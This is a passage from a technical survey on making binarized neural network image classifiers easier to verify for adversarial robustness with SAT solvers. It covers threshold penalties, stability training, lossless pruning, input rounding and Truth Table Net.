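Later work has the same aim. *Distribution-sensitive Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Network* (2021) again transforms the weights to keep weights and activations diverse. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) uses batch normalization before each sign function, partly to make the binary outputs more balanced.

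### How far the two aims conflict

For a neuron with 20 independent, fair inputs, the number of true literals has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The degeneration penalty of Ding and colleagues is zero for thresholds between about 8 and 12, while CBD is zero only for thresholds up to 5, so no threshold makes both zero. In neurons with up to about 13 inputs, some thresholds do. For instance, "at most 2 of 5 true" has a low threshold and holds exactly half the time.

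For neurons with many inputs, a moderate imbalance in the output hardly lowers the threshold. With 200 independent inputs that are each true half the time, the number of true inputs has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7. A neuron that outputs true 88% of the time can then have a threshold of about 92. A threshold of 5 would be 13 standard deviations below the mean, so the output would be practically constant.

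The published thresholds show which kind of neuron CBD produces. Conv-large has about 1.97 million weights on MNIST and 2.47 million on CIFAR-10, divided among 1,226 neurons if each convolutional filter counts as one. These counts and the total sparsity give the average number of inputs per neuron in the adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Mean inputs per neuron | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|
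| MNIST, η = 0 | 290 | 148.3 |
| MNIST, η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 209 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, η = 0 | 241 | 123.8 |
| CIFAR-10, η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 201 | 2.1 |

Without CBD, the mean threshold is almost exactly half the mean number of inputs, as we would expect if activations were balanced. If each of a neuron's n inputs is true half the time, the average count m of true inputs is n/2, even when the inputs are correlated, and a neuron with γ = 0 has a threshold of n/2.

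With the strongest penalty, neurons still have about 200 inputs on average, but no threshold is above 7. If the inputs were roughly independent and equally likely to be true or false, the larger neurons would be constant. Either many of the larger neurons are constant and the network relies mostly on smaller ones, or most of the larger neurons' literals are false on most images. In the second case, many neurons in the previous layer must output the same value most of the time. CBD therefore probably makes many activations strongly unbalanced, unless the inputs of each large neuron change almost together. Jia and Rinard do not report how often their neurons fire, but anyone could measure this on the networks they released.

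### Does imbalance cost accuracy?

Some imbalance can improve accuracy. In *Improving Accuracy of Binary Neural Networks using Unbalanced Activation Distribution*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2020) moved the switching point of the sign function away from zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. They got the idea from ReLU, the standard activation function of real-valued networks, which turns negative values into zero and so produces an unbalanced distribution.

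This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 to 3.0 points in all five networks tested. The largest gain, from 51.2% to 54.2%, was in a binarized version of the 18-layer network ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the best shift for a smaller network was 1.2. If the normalized values followed a standard normal distribution, its neurons would output +1 only about 12% of the time and have an entropy of about 0.5 bits. The best shift for the ResNet-18 version was 2.0, and under the same assumption its neurons would output +1 about 2% of the time.

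The direction of the shift mattered only in networks with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch and makes the distribution lopsided. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, shifts in either direction helped. Adding a shift reduced accuracy in networks with an extra activation function that already unbalanced the outputs.

Kim and colleagues also found that ordinary training barely moves the switching point. The shift γ in batch normalization can move it, but γ's final value depends heavily on its starting value. This may be why thresholds stay near n/2 unless a penalty such as CBD moves them away. Starting γ at a different value would be an easy way to unbalance neurons, but it would lower the thresholds of large neurons only slightly.

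A neuron's entropy is also a poor guide to how much information its layer passes on. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each fires for a different one of ten equally common classes. Each neuron is on 10% of the time and has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but together they identify the class perfectly. Ten balanced neurons that always agree, by contrast, have an entropy of 1 bit each but can distinguish only two groups of images.

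In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) measured the entropy of whole layers. They trained 375 small networks with binary activations and real-valued weights, varied the weight decay, and compared entropy with accuracy at the end of training. Of 19 correlations for different layers, architectures and datasets, 12 were significantly positive, with higher entropy accompanying better accuracy. Four were significantly negative and three were not significant. The correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

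Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer's entropy can fall either because training removes irrelevant information or because the layer stops carrying useful information. In one architecture trained on MNIST, the last hidden layer ended with an entropy of little more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten equally common digits, and the network was 96.8% accurate. With 10,000 test images, their method is reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons, so it could not measure the 512-neuron layers of conv-large.

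Imbalance alone therefore does not explain the accuracy that networks lose with CBD. The penalty also restricts which functions a neuron with hundreds of inputs can compute, and none of these accuracy studies tested thresholds as extreme as "at least 3 of 200".

### Balanced activations and balanced sparsity

A neuron's activation is balanced if it takes both values about equally often over many images. BinMask provides a different kind of balance by spreading zero weights more evenly over the layers, and a network can have either kind without the other. The undefended BinMask version of conv-large on MNIST probably had both, since its mean threshold was about half its mean number of inputs, but most of its queries still timed out.

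Each robustness query covers only images within ε of one original, so a solver does not need neurons that are predictable over the whole test set. Accuracy depends on how outputs differ between images of different classes. A neuron can be true on half of all test images and still keep the same output for every image within ε of each original.

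## Stable neurons and the removal of neurons and layers

A neuron is stable if its output is the same for every input in the region under verification. In a BNN that output is a constant bit, so the neuron's constraint can be dropped from the formula, and the constraints that use the bit become shorter. Narodytska and colleagues added a training term that makes more neurons stable. This made solving 3 to 6 times faster on networks already made sparse by ternary weights. It did not make the networks reliably more robust, and one of them became much easier to attack.

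The idea comes from ReLU networks, where stability is a weaker property than in BNNs. A stable neuron in a BNN has a constant output, but a stable ReLU may not. A ReLU whose input is never positive always outputs zero. A ReLU whose input is never negative passes that input on unchanged, so its output still varies with the image, but the verifier has only one case to consider.

### Carrying bounds through a binarized layer

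To find stable neurons, a program computes a lower and an upper bound for the value z that enters each neuron's sign function. It starts from the allowed range of each pixel and works through the network layer by layer. The smallest possible value of a neuron's weighted sum y combines the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights:

lower(y) = Σ wᵢ·lower(sᵢ) over positive weights + Σ wᵢ·upper(sᵢ) over negative weights + c.

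The upper bound swaps "lower" and "upper" on the right side. Batch normalization then turns the bounds on y into bounds on z, and they trade places if α is negative. If both bounds on z have the same sign, the neuron is stable. (Zero counts as positive here, because the sign function outputs +1 for it.)

Narodytska and colleagues work through the second neuron of their example block, which has weights −1, −1 and 1, no bias, α = 0.1, μ = −1, σ = 1 and γ = 0.2. Suppose the first two inputs are fixed at −1 and the third can be −1 or +1. Then y lies between 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which gives

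lower(z) = 0.1 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 = 0.4 and upper(z) = 0.1 × (3 + 1) + 0.2 = 0.6.

Both bounds are positive, so the output is always +1. (This particular neuron is constant even with all three inputs free, as its threshold of 0 showed earlier.)

The first neuron in the block is unstable with the same two inputs fixed, because its z lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The bounds are simpler in terms of literals. If t of a neuron's n literals are fixed as true and f as false, the number of true literals lies between t and n − f. The neuron is always true if t is at least b, and always false if n − f is less than b. MiniSatCS infers a neuron's output under the same conditions, so it finds the same stable neurons in its first round of propagation, before it makes any guess. Jia and Rinard compute no bounds for hidden neurons when they encode a network, so they can reuse one encoding for every image. Computing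 the bounds first gives a smaller formula, but a different one for each image.

This method can miss stable neurons because it treats a neuron's inputs as unrelated. Suppose one neuron copies an input x and another outputs not-x. Exactly one of these outputs is true, so a later neuron with the constraint "at least 1 of these 2" is always true. But the bounds allow a count of 0, so the neuron appears unstable. The method never makes the opposite error of labeling an unstable neuron stable.

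Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how much simple bounds overestimate the number of unstable neurons in ReLU networks for MNIST. In the third layer, the overestimate was 128.5%. An improved method reduced it to less than 36.8% by replacing each always-active ReLU with its linear formula, so that opposite terms cancel. This improvement does not carry over to BNNs, because a stable neuron in a BNN is constant and has no varying terms to cancel.

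### The stability term

Xiao and colleagues wanted a penalty that would make neurons stable during training. The product sign(lower)·sign(upper) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore used a smooth substitute and added this term to the training error for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + lower(z)·upper(z)).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. For example, the term is about −0.85 for the bounds 0.4 and 0.6, 0 for −1 and 1, and almost exactly 1 for −3 and 3.

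The term is steepest when the product of the bounds is −1. For bounds of −3 and 3, its slope is less than a millionth of the maximum, so it has almost no effect on such a neuron during training. The term therefore acts mainly on neurons that are already fairly close to stable.

Narodytska and colleagues adapted the method to BNNs in two ways. First, the program applies hard tanh to each bound and then the sign function, because the next block takes inputs of −1 or +1. Hard tanh clips values to the range from −1 to 1. This does not affect their sign, but it cuts off gradients on the backward pass, as in ordinary BNN training.

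The second adaptation is to compute the μ and σ for batch normalization only from the images in each training batch. The bounds pass through the same layer, but the program leaves them out of this calculation because they are artificial values that real images might never produce.

Another weakness of the term is that, in a BNN, training could lower it without making any neuron more stable. Multiplying α and γ by the same positive number changes a neuron's bounds but not its output, because the output depends only on the sign of the input. Shrinking both constants toward zero would therefore move the term for an unstable neuron from nearly 1 to about −0.76, even though the neuron would be no more stable. The share of stable neurons is thus a better measure of success than the value of the term.

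### Results on the sparse networks

Narodytska and colleagues added the term to their ternary networks, with and without an L1 penalty. They started from the weights of the trained sparse network because this gave better accuracy. On average, about 40% of the signs became stable.

The table shows the stabilized networks. The figures in brackets are changes from the same kind of network without the term. Formula sizes are averages at ε = 5 grey levels.

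| Dataset | L1 penalty | Accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 95.9% (−0.5) | 42,000 (−33%) | 146,000 (−35%) |
| MNIST | yes | 95.2% (−0.8) | 11,000 (+38%) | 33,000 (+65%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 83.2% (−0.9) | 19,000 (−44%) | 58,000 (−50%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 82.9% (−0.8) | 12,000 (−65%) | 33,000 (−71%) |
| MNIST with backgrounds | no | 78.3% (+0.1) | 12,000 (−50%) | 36,000 (−55%) |
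| MNIST with backgrounds | yes | 80.0% (+1.6) | 10,000 (−41%) | 28,000 (−47%) |

Five of the six formulas shrank by between a third and almost three quarters. The number of nonzero weights barely changed, so sparsity cannot explain the difference. Accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and rose on the digits with backgrounds.

The exception is the MNIST network with the L1 penalty, whose formula grew from 8,000 to 11,000 variables. Narodytska and colleagues do not explain this. The L1 penalty had already made that formula unusually small, so the stability term had less to remove. Training also continued from the earlier weights, so the thresholds and the positions of the zeros could change along with the neurons' stability.

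Solving was still faster for all the stabilized networks, including this one. Part of its speedup may have a different cause, because the solver found many more counterexamples for it. The solver can stop at the first counterexample, but to prove robustness it has to rule out every allowed image.

The benefit did not clearly extend to counting adversarial inputs. Narodytska and colleagues ran ApproxMC3, which estimates how many solutions a formula has, on the images known to have a harmful change. With the stability term, ApproxMC3 finished a larger share of these images within 600 seconds in two of the six comparisons and a smaller share in four. On MNIST with the L1 penalty, the share fell from 100% to 95%, although the two networks had different sets of vulnerable images.

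### Why a stable network need not be robust

Narodytska and colleagues describe their robustness results as mixed. In the most striking case, the MNIST network with the L1 penalty, stabilization raised the number of images with a harmful change at ε = 5 from 13 to 43 out of 100.

A BNN can have many stable neurons around an image without being robust there, because stability concerns the outputs of hidden neurons and robustness concerns the predicted class. If every hidden neuron is stable, the scores are constant and so is the prediction, but a single unstable neuron can be enough to change the class. In the example block, the second neuron is constant and the first changes with x₂. If the class depends on the first neuron, flipping x₂ changes the class even though half the neurons are stable.

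The stability term does not depend on the correct class. A neuron that outputs the same value for every image in the dataset satisfies the term perfectly but carries no information about the image. If stabilization produces many such neurons, the prediction depends on fewer neurons, and a small change to the image may be more likely to change it. This could explain the extra attacks, but Narodytska and colleagues do not report how many neurons were constant over the whole dataset and how many were stable only around individual images.

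They also estimated the average probability that an allowed perturbation was adversarial. On the same two networks, it fell from 0.07 to 0.05, even though the number of vulnerable images more than tripled. The average appears to cover only vulnerable images. If so, adversarial perturbations became slightly rarer around vulnerable images on average, but more images had them.

The networks of Xiao and colleagues had adversarial training as well as the stability term, and there the term did less harm on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, PGD accuracy rose from 91.64% to 92.05%, and natural accuracy fell from 97.75% to 97.33%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the two measures of robustness moved in opposite directions:

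| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| PGD accuracy | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Proved robust within 120 seconds | 7.09% | 20.27% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in proofs mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more images before the time limit. The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between the last two rows, so it was between 7% and 31% before and between 20% and 27% afterwards. The term made robustness easier to prove, but these figures do not show whether the network became more robust.

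A robust network need not be stable either. Hidden neurons can change their outputs as long as the correct class keeps the highest score.

### Following the constants onward

Once a neuron has a constant output, the constraints in the next layer can absorb it. If t of a neuron's literals are always true and f are always false, the constraint "at least b of n" becomes

at least b − t of the remaining n − t − f literals.

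In the example block, x₀ and x₁ are always false. The first neuron's constraint is "at least 2 of x₀, not-x₁ and x₂". Because x₀ is false and not-x₁ is true, the constraint reduces to "at least 1 of x₂", so the neuron copies x₂.

Such constants can come from the query or from the network itself. Without its bias, a weighted sum with n nonzero weights lies between −n and n. The neuron is true when this sum is at least R, so it is always false if R > n and always true if R ≤ −n. When ternary training removes inputs, n shrinks, and a neuron whose R stays the same can become constant for every image. This may be one reason the L1 penalty reduced the size of the MNIST formula much more than it reduced the number of weights.

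The program finds unused neurons by working backward from the output to the input. A neuron is unused if every constraint that takes its output as an input has been deleted or gives it a weight of zero. The program can then delete the neuron's own constraint without changing whether the formula is satisfiable, because that constraint only defines a variable that nothing else uses. The neurons feeding it may then be unused as well. One forward pass for constants and one backward pass for unused neurons are enough, because deleting an unused neuron does not fix the value of any other.

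The example can be followed to the end. Narodytska and colleagues attach an output layer in which class 0 has weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, while class 1 has weights −1 and −1 and a constant of −0.1. The difference between the two scores is

(s₀ − s₁ + 0.5) − (−s₀ − s₁ − 0.1) = 2s₀ + 0.6.

The second neuron, s₁, cancels out, so it would be unused even if it were not constant. The network predicts class 0 when the first neuron is true and class 1 when it is false. Since the first neuron copies x₂, x₂ can replace it, and the whole hidden layer is unnecessary.

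In general, a hidden layer can be removed if each of its neurons is a constant, a copy of an input or the negation of one. The next layer then takes the earlier literals directly as inputs. If two of those inputs are the same literal, that literal counts twice, and the encoding program can list it twice, as it does in the output layer. If a whole layer is constant, every later layer is constant too, so the query needs no search.

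Convolutional layers allow more simplification in the formula than in the network. A filter may be stable at some positions in the image and unstable at others, in which case the encoding program can drop the constraints only for the stable positions. Removing the filter from the network requires its output to be the same constant at every position, apart from special treatment of the image border.

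### Removing parts without changing the network's answers

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, applied this kind of simplification to ReLU networks. They call two networks locally equivalent if both give the same output for every input in a stated domain. Their algorithm uses an integer programming solver to find the largest and smallest values that can enter each ReLU. It removes neurons that always output zero or another constant and adds any nonzero constants to the biases of the next layer. It can also merge some always-active neurons. If all the remaining neurons in a layer are always active, it removes the layer, since that layer computes a linear function.

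They tested it on MNIST networks with two hidden layers, training 31 networks for each setting and allowing every pixel any value from 0 to 1. The results for layers of 100 neurons were:

| L1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed from each layer | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0 and 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 and 11.1 | 15% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 and 24.9 | 31% |

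Networks trained without the penalty had no neurons or layers to remove. With the penalty, the only neurons removed were those that always output zero. No layer was removed, and Serra and colleagues do not expect to remove layers from a trained network unless the domain is very small.

A robustness query has a small domain, but removing a layer is harder in a BNN than in a ReLU network. A ReLU layer becomes linear, and so removable, when all its neurons are active, however many inputs each one has. A BNN layer becomes removable only when each unstable neuron depends on a single input bit, which is easy in a block with three inputs but unlikely in a layer whose neurons have dozens.

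Exact removal spends most of its time searching for neurons to remove. Proving that a neuron is stable requires showing that no input switches it, while one input that turns it on and another that turns it off are enough to prove that it is unstable. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, used this difference to speed up the search. They first ran the training images through the network to rule out neurons that were on for some images and off for others. They then solved a single optimization problem to find inputs that switch as many of the remaining neurons as possible. On CIFAR-10, this was a median of 183 times faster than the previous method. With an L1 penalty too weak to reduce accuracy, they could remove up to 56% of the connections in the CIFAR-10 networks, and about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections in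 the MNIST networks.

In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) remove not only stable neurons but also neurons whose changes cancel out in a later layer and neurons that can be replaced without ever changing the predicted class. The last criterion suits classification, where the exact scores do not matter. Both additional criteria make sense for BNNs, where a neuron can switch without moving any count in the next layer across its threshold. However, they tested only ReLU networks.

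Lahav and Katz used test networks from the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Only 4.2% of the neurons were stable over the whole input domain. They then divided the domain into 32,768 smaller regions and ran their full method on 50 of them. On average, 70.2% of the neurons were stable within a region, and the tests on predicted classes raised the share they could remove to 82.5%.

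Most of the stable neurons took little time to find. Bounds from an integer programming solver, limited to 10 seconds each, identified 68.5% of all neurons as stable. Running 100,000 random inputs showed that another 26.4% were not stable, which left 5.1% for the verifier, with a limit of four hours per query. The verifier found another 1.7% to be stable. Spending hours looking for the last few stable neurons would make little sense for a single robustness query on a BNN, because the SAT solver might answer the query in less time. Looking for neurons that are constant over the whole domain makes more sense, since removing them once benefits every later query.

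Dividing the input domain works with five inputs but not with hundreds of pixels, because the number of regions grows too fast. A robustness query avoids this problem because it covers only one small region around an image. The increase from 4.2% to 70.2% suggests that many neurons may be stable in such regions even when few are stable over the whole input domain, though the share in an image classifier could be quite different.

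### Pruning that changes the function

Ordinary pruning removes parts of a network that only seem unimportant, so it usually requires retraining. Xiao and colleagues used a simple form of pruning that needs no proof of stability. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it was inactive on fewer than 10%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this raised the share of images proved robust from 89.13% to 91.58% and lowered natural accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

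The same rule can be applied to a BNN by replacing a neuron with a constant if it gives the same output on more than 90% of the training images. This produces a different network, because even a neuron whose output is the same on every training image may give a different output on an altered one. Robustness queries concern altered images, so a proof for the pruned network may not hold for the original. Users who want the guarantee have to run the pruned network.

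Exact removal has no such problem and needs no retraining. Ordinary pruning can also reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others, and Serra and colleagues (2021) point out that exact removal avoids this. However, exact removal can remove only what is provably unnecessary, which may be nothing in an ordinarily trained network.

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) combined several ordinary pruning algorithms with several verifiers and found that pruning made verification practical for some of the combinations.

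The evidence on removing neurons and layers comes mostly from real-valued networks. Serra and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their approach could extend to BNNs, but did not test this. Lahav and Katz counted the neurons they removed and expected the smaller networks to be easier to verify, but did not report verification times for them. Narodytska and colleagues cite work that translated BNNs into compact logic graphs and found large reductions in size on some benchmarks, because the networks contained redundant parts. Their own formulas became smaller after stabilization, but the stabilized networks also had different weights. None of these studies took one trained BNN, removed its ineffective layers and timed a SAT solver before and after.

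Such a test would be simple to run on existing networks and especially informative for those that Jia and Rinard trained with cardinality bound decay, where many large neurons may be constant. MiniSatCS already infers constants at the start of each query, so removing constant neurons beforehand might save more time in building the formula than in solving it.

### Later stability training

Newer methods for ReLU networks are designed to avoid the bounds that the original stability term needs. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares an image with an altered copy of it. The ideal measure would be the number of neurons that are active for both images or inactive for both, but that count has no useful gradient, so the method uses the cosine similarity between the values entering each layer's neurons for the two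 images. It gives more weight to layers with fewer neurons.

During training, a gradient-based search looks for the altered image within ε that makes the two sets of values least similar. The network then learns to classify the original correctly and to keep the values similar. This takes less computation than calculating bounds, but it tests only one altered image at a time, so it cannot guarantee that a neuron is stable over the whole region.

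The table gives results for their largest MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million parameters. They trained it at ε = 0.3 with either the stability term of Xiao and colleagues or neuron behavior consistency, then ran a leading verifier for up to 120 seconds per image.

| ε in verification | Stable neurons, stability term | Proved robust, stability term | Stable neurons, consistency | Proved robust, consistency |
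|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 86.0% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |

Natural accuracy was 99.3% with the stability term and 99.0% with consistency. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. At ε = 0.2, the verifier proved 88.5% of the images robust.

The last row shows that the share of stable neurons alone is not a reliable guide to how easily a network can be verified. At ε = 0.3, more than half the neurons were stable with consistency training, yet the verifier finished no proofs. With both methods combined, the share was almost the same, 53.8%, but the verifier proved 38.9% of the images robust. Verification evidently also depends heavily on which neurons remain unstable and how much they affect the scores.

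The comparison may also be unfair to the older method. Liu and colleagues tested a smaller network, named after that method, with about 170,000 parameters. When they trained it with the stability term, the verifier proved only 3.9% of images robust at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues had reported 80.68% for a network of about that size, with the same time limit. Besides the stability term, they had used an L1 penalty, removed small weights and pruned neurons that rarely switched, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

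*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) again uses bounds, but replaces the tanh term with a penalty on the average "distance to stability". This distance depends on how far a neuron's bounds are from zero, and is zero once the neuron is stable. Moving a bound closer to zero can help even if the neuron stays unstable, because it tightens the solver's linear approximation of the ReLU. A SAT formula has no such approximation, so a BNN would gain less from neurons that are almost stable.

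Liu and colleagues mention the SAT-friendly networks of Narodytska and colleagues as related work but did not test their own method on a BNN. Their ideal measure would fit a BNN well, since values with the same sign produce the same output. The cosine similarity might fit less well because it depends mostly on neurons with large values, while the outputs most likely to switch belong to neurons with values close to zero.

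## Architecture: coarse inputs, the output layer and neurons with few inputs

A neuron is constant around an image if none of the attacker's changes to the image can alter the neuron's output. Training can make more neurons constant, and so can rounding the inputs so coarsely that the attacker cannot change the rounded values of many pixels. Jia and Rinard's EEV system rounds its inputs this way and has an output layer that lets the solver compare classes by counting. Two other architectures, Truth Table Net and logic gate networks, give each unit so few inputs that its formula stays small regardless of the weights or gates learned in training.

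### Rounding the inputs

The first layer of a BNN usually receives real numbers or 8-bit integers, and encoding arithmetic on these takes many clauses. Jia and Rinard therefore divide each input value x, between 0 and 1, by a step size s, round the result to a whole number v, and give the network v·s. All inputs share the factor s, so the encoding program can move it into the batch normalization constants and work only with whole numbers.

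If the attacker can make v any whole number from a to b, the encoding uses b − a Boolean variables:

v = a + t₁ + … + t₍b₋a₎.

Suppose two Boolean variables, t₁ and t₂, encode a value v that can be 3, 4 or 5. The value is 3 if both are false, 4 if exactly one is true, and 5 if both are true. The clause "t₁ or not-t₂" rules out the setting where only t₂ is true, so the solver does not search the case v = 4 twice. In general, the true variables must come before the false ones, like the filled part of a thermometer, so the method is called thermometer encoding. With k variables, it has k + 1 allowed settings instead of 2ᵏ.

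A first-layer neuron remains a cardinality constraint. Each t becomes one of its literals, and the fixed part a only shifts its threshold.

### At most one variable per input

For each dataset, Jia and Rinard set s slightly above twice the largest ε they consider. The consequences below are calculated from their published settings.

An attacker can move x within an interval of length 2ε. The points where rounding switches from one level to the next are s apart, so if 2ε < s, the interval contains at most one of them. Each input can then reach at most two levels, so it needs at most one variable and no ordering clauses.

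On MNIST, s is 0.61. The switching points are 0.305 and 0.915, which leaves three levels. At ε = 0.3:

| Original pixel | Range open to the attacker | Reachable levels | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 0.31 to 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

About four-fifths of the pixels in MNIST images are black, so a typical query has about 150 free input variables instead of 784. A first-layer filter's output is constant before the solver starts wherever the filter covers only black background. With 256 grey levels, a black pixel would need about 76 variables and the pixel at 0.5 about 153.

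On CIFAR-10, the quantization step s is 0.064, which gives 17 levels, each about 16.3 grey levels wide. At ε = 8/255 the attacker's interval is 16 grey levels long, so almost every value is close enough to a switching point to need one variable. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so it needs about 3,000 free variables. With 256 levels, each value could need up to 16 variables, or about 49,000 per image. At ε = 2/255 the interval is four grey levels long, so about three-quarters of the values cannot change level if they are spread evenly.

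### How much coarse inputs may explain

The networks in each main comparison used the same step size, so coarse inputs do not explain the speedups from BinMask or cardinality bound decay. Coarse inputs alone are also not enough to make solving fast. The undefended conv-large networks for MNIST took three-level pixels as input, and without a threshold penalty most of their queries timed out.

Coarse inputs may explain part of why the remaining solving times are so short, but Jia and Rinard report no solving times for the same design at different step sizes. The closest comparison is between the two BinMask versions of conv-small for CIFAR-10 described earlier. The version with 256 input levels took 0.31 seconds on average, and the version with 17 took 0.003 seconds at a slightly smaller ε. The two networks were trained separately, so rounding may account for only part of the hundredfold difference.

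On MNIST, rounding also blocks some attacks. It removes changes of up to 0.3 in every background pixel before they reach the rest of EEV's networks, while a real-valued network that reads the pixels directly has to withstand them. The proofs are still valid because rounding is part of the network. But Jia and Rinard compare their verifiable accuracy with that of Xiao and colleagues' real-valued networks, and some of the BNNs' robustness in that comparison may come from rounding, which a real-valued network could use too.

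This protection ends abruptly. At ε = 0.31, every black pixel could reach the middle level, so an attacker could change the whole background. Rounding can also magnify small changes. Darkening a white pixel from 1 to 0.9 moves it from level 2 to level 1, which the network receives as a drop of 0.61.

Jia and Rinard argue that a robust network should ignore changes of up to ε, so a step of 2ε should not discard useful information. They tried a few step sizes and saw no noticeable effect on test accuracy.

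Narodytska and colleagues used even coarser inputs, with one bit per pixel. Batch normalization followed by a step function produces the bit, so the cut-off is learned during training. A pixel's bit can change only if the pixel's value is within ε of the cut-off. EEV's three MNIST levels are equivalent to two cut-offs fixed in advance.

Jia and Rinard count the extra information as an advantage of their method. Their fully connected MNIST network used s = 0.1, which gives 11 levels, and was 97.14% accurate. They compare it with a one-bit network by Narodytska and colleagues that had slightly more nonzero weights but was 95.2% accurate. The two groups also used different training methods, so the inputs may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

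### Activations of 0 and 1

EEV uses activations of 0 and 1, so its translation into logic skips the substitution sᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1 and the division by two in the first section's derivation.

Activations of 0 and 1 also simplify padding, because a padded zero is an input that is always false. Suppose a neuron's constraint is "at least 2 of x₀, not-x₁ and x₂", and x₀ lies outside the image. The constraint becomes "at least 2 of not-x₁ and x₂", so both must be true. In a network with activations of −1 and +1, zero is a third value that a Boolean variable cannot represent, so the encoding program has to treat the edges of the image separately. Narodytska and colleagues avoided this issue because they tested only fully connected networks.

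### An output layer that compares counts

Batch normalization in the output layer multiplies each class's weighted sum yᵢ by a scale kᵢ and adds a shift dᵢ. Class i therefore beats class j when

kᵢyᵢ + dᵢ > kⱼyⱼ + dⱼ.

If the scales differ, the activations count by arbitrary real amounts, which a cardinality constraint cannot express. Jia and Rinard therefore use one scale k for all classes. If k is positive, dividing by it gives

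yᵢ − yⱼ > (dⱼ − dᵢ)/k.

The coefficients on the left are now integers from −2 to 2, and the encoding program can list a literal twice where needed, as it does for ternary weights.

Jia and Rinard measured the effect on an undefended conv-small network for CIFAR-10:

| Batch normalization in the output layer | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared scale | 55.22% | 1.29 |
| A separate scale for each class | 54.74% | 1.29 |
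| None | 52.04% | 1.35 |

Each version was trained only once, so the half-point difference between the first two could be chance. The shared scale therefore causes no measurable loss of accuracy, while removing normalization lowers accuracy by about three points. Multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot change which class scores highest, so any benefit of the scale itself must come from its effect on training.

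### Filters small enough to tabulate

BinMask and cardinality bound decay encourage small constraints but do not guarantee them. In *Truth-Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022) instead gave each filter so few binary inputs that a program can list its output for every combination in a table. They generally used at most nine inputs, or at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The SAT formula encodes only this table, so the weights inside the filter can be real numbers.

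A filter that covers a k × k patch of c channels normally has k²c inputs. A 2 × 2 filter over 32 channels has 128, far too many to tabulate its output for every combination of inputs. The network therefore divides the channels into groups, and each filter takes inputs from only one group. With 16 groups of two channels, a 2 × 2 filter has eight inputs.

Each filter is a small two-layer network. The first layer computes several real values from the inputs, and the second combines them into one number, which a step function turns into a bit. Adding more intermediate values does not enlarge the table. In one CIFAR-10 network trained for a large ε, using eight times as many intermediate values as outputs raised natural accuracy from 28.05% to 47.12%. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the step functions, and the rest of the filter trains like an ordinary real-valued network.

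Benamira and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a simpler, one-layer filter whose weights are 10, −1, 3 and −5. Its output is true when

10x₀ − x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₃ > 0.

Trying all 16 combinations shows that this happens exactly when x₀ is true, or when x₂ is true and x₃ is false. In CNF, the condition is

(x₀ or x₂) and (x₀ or not-x₃).

The input x₁ never affects the output, so the formula omits it. Four clauses are enough to define a variable for the output. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds the smallest formula for tables with up to 12 inputs, and other methods find compact formulas for up to 16.

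A binarized neuron can only compare the number of true literals with a threshold. A two-layer filter with a nonlinear function between its layers can also compute functions that no single binarized neuron can, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true".

The tables also simplify each robustness query. If x₀ is true and cannot change within ε, the example filter is always true, and the encoding program can leave it out. At the larger ε for each dataset, the 2022 formulas had about a fifth as many clauses as BNN formulas on MNIST and a ninth as many on CIFAR-10.

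The output layer still computes large counts because it adds up the bits from all filter positions, using one-bit weights. The largest network in these verification tests has 8,112 such bits before BinMask removes some connections.

### Truth Table Net compared with BNNs

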